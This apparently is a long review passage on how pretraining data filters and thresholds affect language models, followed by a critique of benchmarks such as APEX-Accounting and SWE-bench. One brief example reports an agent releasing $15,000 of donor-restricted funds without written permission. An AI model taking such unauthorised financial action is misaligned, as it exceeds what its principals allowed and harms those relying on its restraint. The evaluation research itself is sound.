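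After training on 128 million image-text pairs, counting repeats, average accuracy across 18 tasks was 7.5 points higher with the filtered set than with the unfiltered pool. After about 450 million, the unfiltered pool gave higher accuracy. By then, training had gone through the filtered set about 35 times and the whole pool fewer than four times. The best CLIP score threshold also became less strict with more training. With a budget of 32 million pairs, keeping the top 10–20% worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst, and at 640 million the order was reversed.

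To predict such reversals, Goyal and colleagues describe a model's error after *n* training examples as

*y* = *an*ᵇ + *d*,

where *d* is the error that remains however long training lasts, and *b* is negative. A more negative *b* means that the error falls faster. They assume that *b* shrinks towards zero with repetition, so that for an example the model has already seen *k* times it is

*b* × (1/2)^(*k*/τ),

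where τ is the number of repetitions that halves it. If *b* is twice as large for filtered pictures as for unfiltered ones, then after τ repetitions the filtered pictures are no more useful than new unfiltered ones.

The figures don't transfer directly to text. Developers often train CLIP models for 30 or 40 epochs but language models for only three or four. CLIP training also compares pictures with each other's captions, so a larger pool offers many more comparisons, and Goyal and colleagues expect that the reversal could come much later with more data. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering*, a 2026 study of vision-language models, reports the same pattern. Training only on the 30% of pairs that CLIP scored highest was harmful in the long run, so the researchers mixed those pairs with the full dataset.

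### Larger models

A looser filter may become the better choice with scale, even when no training text is repeated. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) ranked the text in Nemotron-CC by its similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. They measured training compute in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), which total roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

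They fitted curves to the results and estimated which share gave the highest average accuracy on ten benchmarks. Below 10²¹ operations it was most likely the top 3%, around 10²² the top 10%, and beyond 10²³ the top 30%. They summarise the trend as

*F* = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25,

where *F* is the best percentage to keep and *C* is the number of operations. A budget 10,000 times larger therefore calls for ten times as much of the pool.

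The runs behind these curves ended at 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the advantage of the top 30% at 10²³ is a projection. Taken literally, the formula puts the best share to keep at 100% by about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but Mizrahi and colleagues caution that another kind of curve might fit better near that end. Keeping 100% would also not mean training on the raw web, because Nemotron-CC is already cleaned and deduplicated.

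Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that large models can learn from noisy, varied text that small ones can't use. In their main comparison, they increased model size and the amount of training text together. When they kept model size fixed and only trained for longer, the best filter became less strict much more gradually, which suggests that size matters more than length of training. They also assumed an unlimited supply of text. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC has only 630 billion tokens, while developers commonly train on more than 15 trillion, so they would have to repeat that selection about 24 times. That repetition would be another reason to use a less strict filter.

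Nait Saada and colleagues, most of them also at Apple, looked for the same trend and found no clear one once they allowed for noise, although they titled an appendix "Optimal thresholds vary with compute". They think Mizrahi and colleagues reached a different conclusion by extrapolating.

The two results may be compatible. The largest training run that Nait Saada and colleagues list, with 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, used about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the top 3% was most likely to perform best at every budget below 10²¹ operations, so smaller experiments would show little change in the best share. The two groups also used different scores. A direct test would require training models on several shares of the same pool at 10²³ operations, which is expensive.

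### Training on the unfiltered crawl

Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset would give the best model if computing cost nothing. For a dataset *D*, they define

*L**(*D*) = min over *M* and *N* of ℓ(𝒜(*D*, *M*, *N*)),

where 𝒜 is the training procedure, *M* the number of parameters, *N* the number of training steps, and ℓ the loss of the finished model on test text. *L** is the lowest loss anyone could get from the dataset with any size of model and any length of training. A filter is worth using at unlimited cost only if *L** is lower for the filtered set than for the whole pool.

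Nobody can compute this for all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and filtered each one. This preserves the proportions, since a filter that keeps 13% of the crawl also keeps about 13% of a sample. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters for varying lengths of time, until the loss levelled off or they ran out of compute. They evaluated the models by their average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic text.

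One study compared an unfiltered pool of 670 million tokens with the output of five filters. For a 15-million-parameter model, the pool did worse than every filtered set except the strictest and showed no sign of catching up. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it overtook all five filtered sets after enough training, and did so sooner with larger models. The pool went from the worst dataset to the best as the computing budget grew.

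DCLM-Baseline keeps only 14 million tokens of such a small pool, which may be too few for any model. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than RefinedWeb had, and the full pool still gave better results. Results on three question-answering tests were much noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

#### Tests with artificial junk

To find out how much bad text a model can tolerate, they added two kinds of junk to the pool. One was random sequences drawn from 10,000 made-up words of three to eight letters. The other was additional web pages with each page's words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the pool.

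Both kinds of junk, random strings and shuffled pages, hurt the smallest model. With random strings, the gap narrowed as models grew. With shuffled pages, the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than it had on the pool alone, in every mixture except the one with eight times as much junk, which hadn't caught up after 100 billion training tokens. The shuffled pages were new to the model, so they could still teach it which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris" in a scrambled sentence about the capital of France.

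The advantage disappeared for the first word of a document, when a model has no earlier text to indicate whether the document is shuffled. This suggests that large models tolerate junk by detecting it and handling it separately.

Mohri and colleagues describe this mathematically with a simple linear model that can store *r* patterns and has to learn several tasks. If the inputs of the tasks are completely distinct, the lowest possible error is

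σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise,

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns in descending order. A model with enough room stores every pattern, and junk does no harm. A smaller one loses the weakest patterns. If the tasks are otherwise alike and their outputs don't overlap, σ² is proportional to how often a task occurs, so the model loses the rarest tasks first. On this account, junk in the training text threatens rare skills when the model is too small, and stops doing so when it is large enough.

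#### When filtering should help

False text is a different problem, because nothing in the question tells the model which answer to trust. For this case, Mohri and colleagues treat the model as taking a vote among similar passages in its training text. Let *p* be the share of those passages that give the right answer, and let ρ be the filter's rate of keeping wrong passages divided by its rate of keeping right ones. After filtering, the right answer's share is

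*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)ρ).

Filtering helps only if ρ is below 1, meaning that wrong passages are less likely to pass the filter than right ones. When 90% of passages are right, a filter with ρ = 0.5 raises the share of right passages to about 95%, and one with ρ = 2 lowers it to about 82%. ρ can differ between subjects. A filter that favours formal prose might have a low ρ for astronomy and a high one for home repair, if people who know how to fix things write informally. Mohri and colleagues expect little benefit from filtering on the subjects they checked, where supporting passages already far outnumbered refuting ones.

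### Extrapolation to the whole web

The samples are tiny compared with Common Crawl, so Mohri and colleagues measured how the crossing point moves as the pool grows, though only for RefinedWeb. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one epoch before the unfiltered pool gave better results than the filtered one at 670 million tokens, three at 2 billion, and ten at 10 billion. As the pool grew 15-fold, the training needed grew about 150-fold. Larger models needed fewer epochs, and the 80-million-parameter model had no crossing point at 10 billion tokens.

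They then projected the crossing point for the full 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four epochs. Both give about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest current training runs, about 5 × 10²⁶, and ten times the 10²⁹ they cite as a forecast for 2030.

The agreement between the two projections is limited reassurance, because each is a straight line through at most five points, one per model size. The one-billion-parameter model's ten-epoch crossing took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and the projection extends to more than a billion times that. The implied models also differ greatly. With 10³⁰ operations, four epochs of 240 trillion tokens would require about 170 trillion parameters, whereas 600 tokens per parameter would mean about 17 trillion parameters and some 42 epochs. The largest model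 in the study had 7 billion parameters.

Later work also casts doubt on a fixed number of epochs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the recommended number falls as models and datasets grow, and that four epochs suits only models of around 3 billion parameters trained on roughly the Chinchilla amount of text. But *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best number of repetitions for high-quality text rises moderately with model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) also finds that the ranking of repetition counts changes with model size. In its experiment with a 520-million-parameter model, cutting the repetitions of a mathematical and scientific collection from sixteen to eight lowered the loss.

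The filtered sets may also have been at a disadvantage because weight decay was set too low. Weight decay keeps a model's parameters small and makes it less prone to memorising repeated text, so it matters more for small sets like these. Mohri and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.5, but Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that a value of 1.0 reduced their measure of the damage from repetition by about 70%. With stronger weight decay, the filtered sets might have stayed competitive for longer, although the unfiltered pool could have benefited too.

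The whole web also contains a larger share of duplicates than a small sample does. Mohri and colleagues don't expect this to change their general conclusion. But *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments with models of up to 344 million parameters, repeated text within a dataset made training less efficient. It warns developers against using this result to discard text in minority languages or subjects just because it looks repetitive.

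### Thresholds at current budgets

The study by Mohri and colleagues gives no reason to train a leading model on the raw web at today's computing budgets, and they expect filtering to remain important when computing is limited. The result could matter sooner where text is scarce. With a pool of 10 billion tokens, unfiltered data overtook filtered data at 6 × 10²⁰ operations, a tenth of the largest run used for the curves of Mizrahi and colleagues. A developer working with a language that has only 10 billion tokens online could train at that scale. But the experiments measured loss only on English text, so it is still unknown whether unfiltered data would also overtake filtered data in such a language.

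There are many intermediate choices between using the raw web and keeping only the top few percent. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tested five mixtures of DCLM-Baseline and unfiltered text from DCLM-Pool, with different amounts of repetition. Using unfiltered text without repetition worked better than repeating strictly filtered text, but the researchers think a moderate filter with some repetition would probably beat both. Their other main finding is that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated text than ordinary models do. Mohri and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models.

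Developers can also avoid a single cut-off. *InfoLaw* (2026) describes sorting documents into layers by quality score and giving the better layers more weight. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using different rules for different kinds of web page. Beam's developers found that common hand-written filters at their usual thresholds removed a lot of good technical text, so they first divided the pages by domain. They then applied quality classifiers to general English, science and code, but not to mathematics.

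### Average loss and rare skills

These studies choose a threshold by its effect on an average, and an average can improve while a particular skill gets worse. If a kind of text makes up a share ε of the test set, the average loss is

(1 − ε) × (loss on other text) + ε × (loss on that text).

For example, the classifier used by Deas and colleagues labelled 0.07% of documents in C4 as African American Language, and far fewer in FineWeb-Edu. If a model's loss on those C4 documents rose by 1, its perplexity on them would be 2.7 times as high. But if the documents are of average length, its loss on C4 as a whole would rise by only 0.0007, and its average loss over the three test sets used by Mohri and colleagues would rise by about 0.0002. A slight improvement on ordinary prose would be enough to offset these increases.

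The same arithmetic means that their results neither confirm nor rule out a benefit for speakers of a dialect. An unfiltered pool keeps whatever dialect text it has, and if large models can keep different kinds of text apart, they should be able to learn the rare kinds too. But the pool has to contain enough of that text, and the model has to be large enough to learn it as well as the more common kinds. Gao's results are another reason to look beyond the average, because the best threshold differed between tasks even when every model had the same amount of text. Mohri and colleagues could check this without further training by running their finished models on dialect writing or repair guides and looking for the crossing point on each separately.

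## Filtering on several properties instead of one score

A developer who worries that one threshold will cost a model a rare skill can lower it, but more junk then gets through. Another option is to record several properties of each page and filter on those. The case for this rests on the claim that a document's value for training is not a single number. The scores in this example are invented:

| Document | Step-by-step reasoning | Local knowledge | Everyday speech | Total |
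|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked algebra exercise | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Fishermen's memories of their harbour | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Short news summary | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

A filter that uses only the total treats the exercise and the memories alike, although they would teach a model different things. A threshold of 7 drops both and keeps the summary, which is not the best source for either mathematics or speech.

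Developers who know what they want can weight the properties and combine them into one score, but most want one model to do many things. A page's value also depends on what else is in the training set. Another algebra exercise adds little to a set that already has a million, while the only account of a harbour may add a lot. A score computed from one page at a time can't reflect this. However, measuring variety across trillions of tokens takes a lot of compute, and *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason developers rarely select for quality and variety together.

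Existing quality scores disagree about which pages are good. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated high quality, only 10% got that rating from both. For their own dataset, they gave each page the highest of its ratings from three classifiers. This put 25% of the text in the top class, versus 9% to 14% for each classifier alone, and models trained on it scored about a point higher on average.

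### Timeliness and cultural specificity

Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, looked for good text among pages that a combined score had ranked too low. They work at Amazon and used a proprietary web corpus, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. An ensemble of three classifiers had sorted the corpus into 200 buckets, with the best pages in bucket 200. According to the researchers, conventional pipelines train mainly on that top bucket. They tested buckets 191–199, just below it, and buckets 150–190, which hold about five times as much text and which many pipelines discard. (In one experiment, they give the lower range as 131–190.)

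They described each page using twelve properties from *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a labelled web dataset. These include the page's topic, the depth of its reasoning and the education it assumes. They added two more properties, timeliness and cultural specificity. Timeliness runs from 1 for breaking news to 5 for "completely evergreen" text, such as mathematics, history and how-to guides. Cultural specificity runs from 1 for local restaurant reviews to 5 for "completely universal" text, such as formal science.

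To check that the new labels weren't repeating the old ones, they computed the normalised mutual information,

NMI(*X*, *Y*) = I(*X*; *Y*) / √(H(*X*) H(*Y*)),

where I is the information that one property gives about the other and H is a property's entropy. It is 0 for unrelated properties and 1 when each determines the other. The highest value for timeliness was 0.21, with document type, and the highest for cultural specificity was 0.11, with timeliness. The labels therefore carry new information, though this doesn't show that the information is correct or useful.

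#### The two-pass search

Fourteen properties with several levels each allow far too many combinations to train a model on each one. In the first pass, Varshney and colleagues tested one label at a time. They kept only the pages with that label, trained models on 42.8 billion tokens of them, and compared the results with a model trained on the unfiltered tier. The five labels that did best were for pages that were evergreen, assumed at least a high-school education, reasoned in several steps, described a procedure, or required the reader to apply knowledge.

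In the second pass, they combined these labels with "and" and "or" into twelve filters. The best one kept pages that were evergreen, assumed at least a high-school education and had at least intermediate reasoning. It kept 10.3% of buckets 191–199. They then trained further models on up to 56.6 billion tokens to confirm the result.

They judged the models by their loss on the correct answers to five benchmarks. The table compares models trained on filtered text with a model trained on the unfiltered top bucket. A negative figure means a lower loss.

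| Benchmark | Buckets 191–199, filtered | Buckets 150–190, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −2.5% | about +18% |
| Minerva-Math (harder mathematics) | −10.9% | about +14% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | −13.7% | −12.3% |
| MBPP (short programs) | −13.7% | −11.1% |

Filtered text from just below the usual cut-off was better than the top bucket on all four of these tests, and text from further down was better for programming. In mathematics, the lower tier was worse than the top bucket, but filtering still reduced its loss by 18% on GSM8K and 26.5% on Minerva-Math. On the fifth benchmark, MMLU, filtering buckets 191–199 lowered the loss from 17.17 to 16.82, but the top bucket's loss was lower still, at 16.20.

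These results show that a combined score can rank text low even when it is useful for particular skills. They don't show how many more questions the models would answer correctly, because a 10% lower loss doesn't mean a 10% higher score. Varshney and colleagues also chose the filter using the same five benchmarks they later used to confirm it, which favours that filter. They use "reasoning" to mean the average score on two mathematics tests.

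#### What the filters gave up

Keeping only culturally universal pages from buckets 191–199 improved mathematics and programming results but slightly lowered the MMLU score. Varshney and colleagues attribute the drop to MMLU's questions on law, social science and regional history. The loss could be larger for local customs, regional cooking or current events, which none of the five benchmarks concentrates on. Almost 90% of the universal text was reference, educational or academic material.

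Filtering for evergreen text has a similar drawback. The researchers give the example of a detailed analysis of a recent policy change, which the filter removes as time-sensitive even though it can be educational and well reasoned. Their mixture of 10% time-sensitive, 15% intermediate and 75% evergreen text lowered the loss on Minerva-Math by 7.8%, compared with 11.8% for purely evergreen text. A developer whose users ask about politics might accept the smaller improvement.

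Joining properties with "and" can narrow coverage more than a single threshold, since a page has to pass every condition. The loosest "or" filter kept 63% of the tier. Models trained on broadly filtered data generally did better on MMLU, while those trained on strictly filtered data generally did better in mathematics. Varshney and colleagues therefore suggest using broad filters while a model learns general knowledge and strict ones in a later stage aimed at reasoning.

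### Topic and format quotas

Developers can also decide directly how much of each kind of text to include. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and comment sections. To find good proportions, they trained 512 small models on different mixtures of topics and another 512 on mixtures of formats. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts test loss from the mixture.

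They looked for the best mixture of training text for each of two tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. The best mixture for MMLU had much more science and academic writing, while the best one for HellaSwag had more about home, hobbies, fashion and beauty, and many more tutorials. In the audit by Lucy and colleagues, home inspection and women's fashion were among the subjects that some filters removed most often.

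Wettig and colleagues then used a mixture aimed at both tests to set a quota for each combination of topic and format. They filled each quota with the pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored highest, so the quality threshold varied by category. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens.

| Selection | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 57.5 | 30.3 | 51.6 |
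| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 56.0 | 34.3 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier with quotas | 62.5 | 34.2 | 56.2 |

Filtering with the classifier alone raised the average score but made the model worse at HellaSwag than filtering without it. Adding quotas reversed that loss while barely lowering the MMLU score. The quotas were tuned for HellaSwag and MMLU, but the average score on the other seven tests also rose by 1.6 points.

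Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's benefit comes from favouring certain topics and formats. They copied FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each category. This kept 84% of the classifier's average gain. The same procedure kept only 35% of the gain from the DCLM classifier, which seems to depend more on choosing particular pages within a category.

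Quotas correct a bias between categories but not one within them. Suppose home repair pages score half a standard deviation below equally good astronomy pages. Thresholds of 1.5 standard deviations for home repair and 2 for astronomy then keep the same share of both. But if the score favours formal prose, the filter is still more likely to remove a repair guide written in dialect than an equally good one written formally.

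### Thresholds for each language

Rules tuned to English can fail badly in other languages. A limit on average word length, for example, doesn't suit both Chinese, which has short words when measured in characters, and German, which has long ones. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, adapted the thresholds of one pipeline to 1,868 combinations of language and script. For language identification, they set the threshold at

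max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}},

using the scores of all pages that the classifier assigned to that language. An earlier dataset, mC4, had required 0.7 for every language. In training experiments, Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8, but Swahili did best at around 0.3. Even that low threshold removed almost 65% of the Swahili pages, so 0.7 would have removed still more.

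To set thresholds for the rules about the surface of the text, they compared several methods by training 207 models in nine languages. One method that did well chooses the threshold that removes the same share of a language's Wikipedia as the English threshold removes from English Wikipedia. This adapts the rule to the language but keeps Wikipedia as the standard. The finished dataset gave better results than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, though some datasets that specialists designed for one language did better still.

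The best share of pages for a quality classifier to keep also seems to vary. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) raised a French model's average score from 40.6 to 42.1 by keeping 15% of pages instead of 10%. In Arabic, keeping 56% gave a score of 37.6, while keeping 10% and repeating it ten times gave 37.0. Spanish also improved at 15%, but only by 0.4 points, which is less than the 0.8-point change in the French score from using a new random seed for the classifier.

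Separate thresholds can keep a language in the dataset without providing a varied sample of it. In 70% of the language-script combinations in FineWeb2, more than half the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. One reason is that many languages have little else online. Penedo and colleagues also point to the language classifier, whose training examples for these languages often came from the Bible. The classifier may therefore fail to recognise the same language in a shopping list or an argument between neighbours.

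### Cleaning pages line by line

A web page with a good article can fail a filter because of its menus and advertisements. The *FLUX* pipeline is designed to save such pages by deleting only the bad lines. Its developers compared four versions using models with 530 million parameters.

| Version | Tokens left (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Web-address and language filters only | 42.4 | 41.8 |
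| With rules that drop whole pages | 23.4 | 44.2 |
| With line cleaning and an extra page filter added | 21.0 | 44.7 |
| Final version | 27.2 | 45.5 |

Line cleaning saved no text while the page-level rules stayed as strict as before. The gain came in the final version, for which the developers dropped C4's block list and added six rules for deleting lines. They made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The final version still discards any page that loses more than 5% of its tokens to cleaning, so it can discard a sound repair guide because the website it appears on is cluttered.

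### Rewriting low-scoring pages

To make use of the lowest-scoring pages, Su and colleagues had a language model, Mistral NeMo, paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia, which turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. They then trained two models with eight billion parameters, one on a mixture that included the original pages and the other on the same mixture with the rewritten pages in their place. The model trained on the rewritten pages had a higher average score, 54.0 compared with 52.5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also tested Wikipedia-style rewriting but trained no models, which left open whether it makes text more useful for training. The result from Su and colleagues partly answers that question by showing that it can do so for weak text.

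However, the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues suspect that the paraphrases introduced some false information, but they didn't check the rewritten pages for accuracy or lost variety. None of their tests measured how well the models understood informal language. A repair guide written in dialect would be paraphrased into standard English, though its instructions might survive. Keeping the original alongside the paraphrase would preserve both the dialect and the instructions.

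The instructions for rewriting can also act as a filter. One prompt that Su and colleagues used on high-scoring pages tells the model to focus on a list of disciplines and to disregard text without useful facts. The list includes law, history and agricultural science, but not cookery, sport or household repairs.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how Nvidia later extended rewriting to the next tier of pages, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Nvidia also translated pages from nine languages into English before scoring them. After training had begun, the developers found that some translated advertisements and everyday conversations had received high scores for quality. They don't explain why, but translation may have given casual text the tidy style that the classifiers rate highly.

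### Who names the properties

Each added property is itself a proxy. In the Amazon study, a language model judged timeliness, a smaller model learned to copy its judgements, and a third, much faster model learned to label the whole corpus. The fast model read only the first 512 tokens of a page. This made little difference for timeliness, but the fast model was 17 percentage points less accurate than the slower model on document type. When properties overlap, adding up their scores also counts whatever they share more than once. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) warns that such correlation biases combined scores and reduces variety.

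Someone also has to name the properties in advance, and a filter can't protect a kind of text that has no label. None of the fourteen properties in the Amazon study records dialect or viewpoint. Wettig and colleagues put mathematics under science and technology, and recipes under tutorials, to keep the number of categories small. They acknowledge that a few fixed categories can obscure important phenomena. Finer categories would help, but 24 topics and 24 formats already make 576 combinations, and ten dialects would raise that to 5,760. Many would contain too few pages to estimate how much of each to include. Even with 576, Wettig and colleagues multiplied the best share for each topic by the best share for each format instead of estimating every combination separately.

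Suppose a developer does add a label for African American Language and sets a quota for it. Filling the quota with the pages that the classifier of Deas and colleagues was most sure about would add hardly any of the language to the training set, because native speakers found no features of it in most such pages from C4. To avoid this, the developer would need speakers to check a sample of the pages that fill the quota.

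## Benchmarks limited to tasks that are easy to grade

A benchmark can only measure skills that its items require, and the criteria for choosing items partly determine which skills those are. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual reasoning benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that expert humans can do in several hours and whose output is easy to grade. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) similarly notes that designers tend to pick questions that are clearly answerable and have a verifiable answer. These criteria are sensible, but each makes some abilities hard to test.

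| Admission criterion | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|
| The task has one agreed answer | Asking for missing information, declining a request, taste |
| A program can grade the output | Clear documentation, tactful letters, code that others can maintain |
| The text contains everything needed | Local knowledge, knowing whom to ask, understanding drawings and objects |
| The task is short | Long collaboration, revising work after criticism |
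| Experts agree on the answer | Judgement where competent people disagree |

If a request lacks a necessary fact, the best response is a question. Many different questions would do, so the task has no single correct answer. Other tasks have good and bad answers that a program can't easily tell apart. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gives the example of documentation in its *Research Update* (2025). Documentation is ordinary prose, so it is hard to check with automatic tests.

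Limiting benchmarks to text leaves out tasks that people find manageable. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%. Informal trials suggested that people can finish the task in well under half an hour.

Requiring experts to agree removes many of the questions on which a profession is divided. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a benchmark maker keeps it only if three independent experts choose the same one. If 95% of the profession favour one answer, the probability of keeping the question is 0.95³ + 0.05³, or about 86%. If 60% do, the probability is 28%. The finished benchmark will therefore have few questions that a good professional would answer by saying that colleagues disagree.

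### Accounting tasks that call for a question

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes an omission of this kind unusually openly. Its benchmark tests agents, which are models that use software over many steps, on 160 bookkeeping tasks in ten invented companies. Each task is a short request, such as checking one ledger against another, and the agent has to find the seven or eight files it needs. Forty-two accounting experts created the tasks and wrote a rubric for each, averaging about 14 yes-or-no criteria. A separate model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In July 2026, the best of nine models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average.

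The benchmark makers chose these tasks from a pool of 599. Before picking the hardest, they removed 24 tasks with incomplete information, in which the model should have refused or asked for clarification. They explain that there were few such tasks and each would have needed a person to respond to the model. They acknowledge that leaving them out is a loss, because accountants constantly have to decide whether to ask a question or proceed on an assumption.

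Removing the 24 tasks probably had little effect on the overall scores. If they were among the 599 tasks, they made up 4% of the pool. At the same share of the final benchmark, a model that passed all of them would have scored four points higher than if it had passed none. That is about the gap between Claude Fable 5 and the runner-up, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which scored 52.6%. The greater loss is that the benchmark does not measure how well a model judges when to ask.

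The scoring also discourages questions. The software that runs the agents treats any message without a further action as the final answer, so an agent that stops to ask something ends its own run, and the grader marks the question against the rubric. Suppose an agent lacks a fact and would guess it correctly with probability *p*. If a correct guess earns one point and a question earns none, guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. In an office, a question might cost *q* minutes and a wrong entry *w* minutes to correct, so asking is better when

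(1 − *p*)*w* > *q*.

If asking a question takes five minutes and correcting a wrong entry takes two hours, an accountant should ask unless they are about 96% sure of the entry. The benchmark's makers checked that the files for the remaining tasks contain everything needed, so the scoring on those tasks is fair. But a developer who tunes an agent for a high score has no reason to teach it when to ask.

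Some of the remaining tasks test a related skill, noticing that permission is missing. In one, Claude Fable 5 mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An agent can lose points for such a mistake, but the tasks give no credit for asking for permission.

Automatic benchmarks can include some steps that an agent cannot complete. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests agents that operate a desktop computer, and also reports how they react when part of a task is impossible. Its tasks have about nine subgoals each, while most tasks in the older OSWorld have one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld. An impossible step is probably easier to include than a missing fact, because the agent only has to recognise it and nobody has to answer a question from the agent.

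### Passing tests and usable code

Programming benchmarks usually run a model's code against tests and count it as correct if it passes them all. In 2025, METR compared this standard with human judgement by giving an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests, and it passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

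The researchers then read 15 of the agent's submissions, one per task, and found that the project could use none of them as they were, including the four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed. The tests correctly showed that the agent had often done the core of the work, but they did not measure the remaining third of the work.

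The sample was tiny, the reviewers were not in charge of the projects, and these projects have stricter standards than most software. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses in a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 submissions from five models without being told whether a person or a model had written the code.

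The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which their projects had once accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

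The difference affects comparisons between models as well as the level of their scores. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its solutions, because many of the additional passing solutions were badly written. METR also found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Acceptance rates seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result was weak, and the gap shrank when METR looked only at models that led the field at release.

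METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may do better. Still, the first comparison helped METR interpret a puzzling result from its randomised trial in early 2025, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down even though models already did well on coding benchmarks.

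### Tests that reject correct code

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark.

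In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to generate diagrams that use Python's type information, and its tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. A correct solution would fail if it used a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single mathematical bug, while the tests came from a change that fixed three.

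These flaws remained after an earlier attempt to remove them. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and screened out those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. This produced the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The screening also made the benchmark less like ordinary work, in which bug reports are often vague and a developer has to ask what the user meant.

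A model that has seen the original solution also has an advantage on strict tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included a recollection of when that parameter was added to the software. The best score on the benchmark was 80.9% in February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting its own results. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in stopping, since leaked problems can make rivals look better.

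OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported similar problems in SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%).

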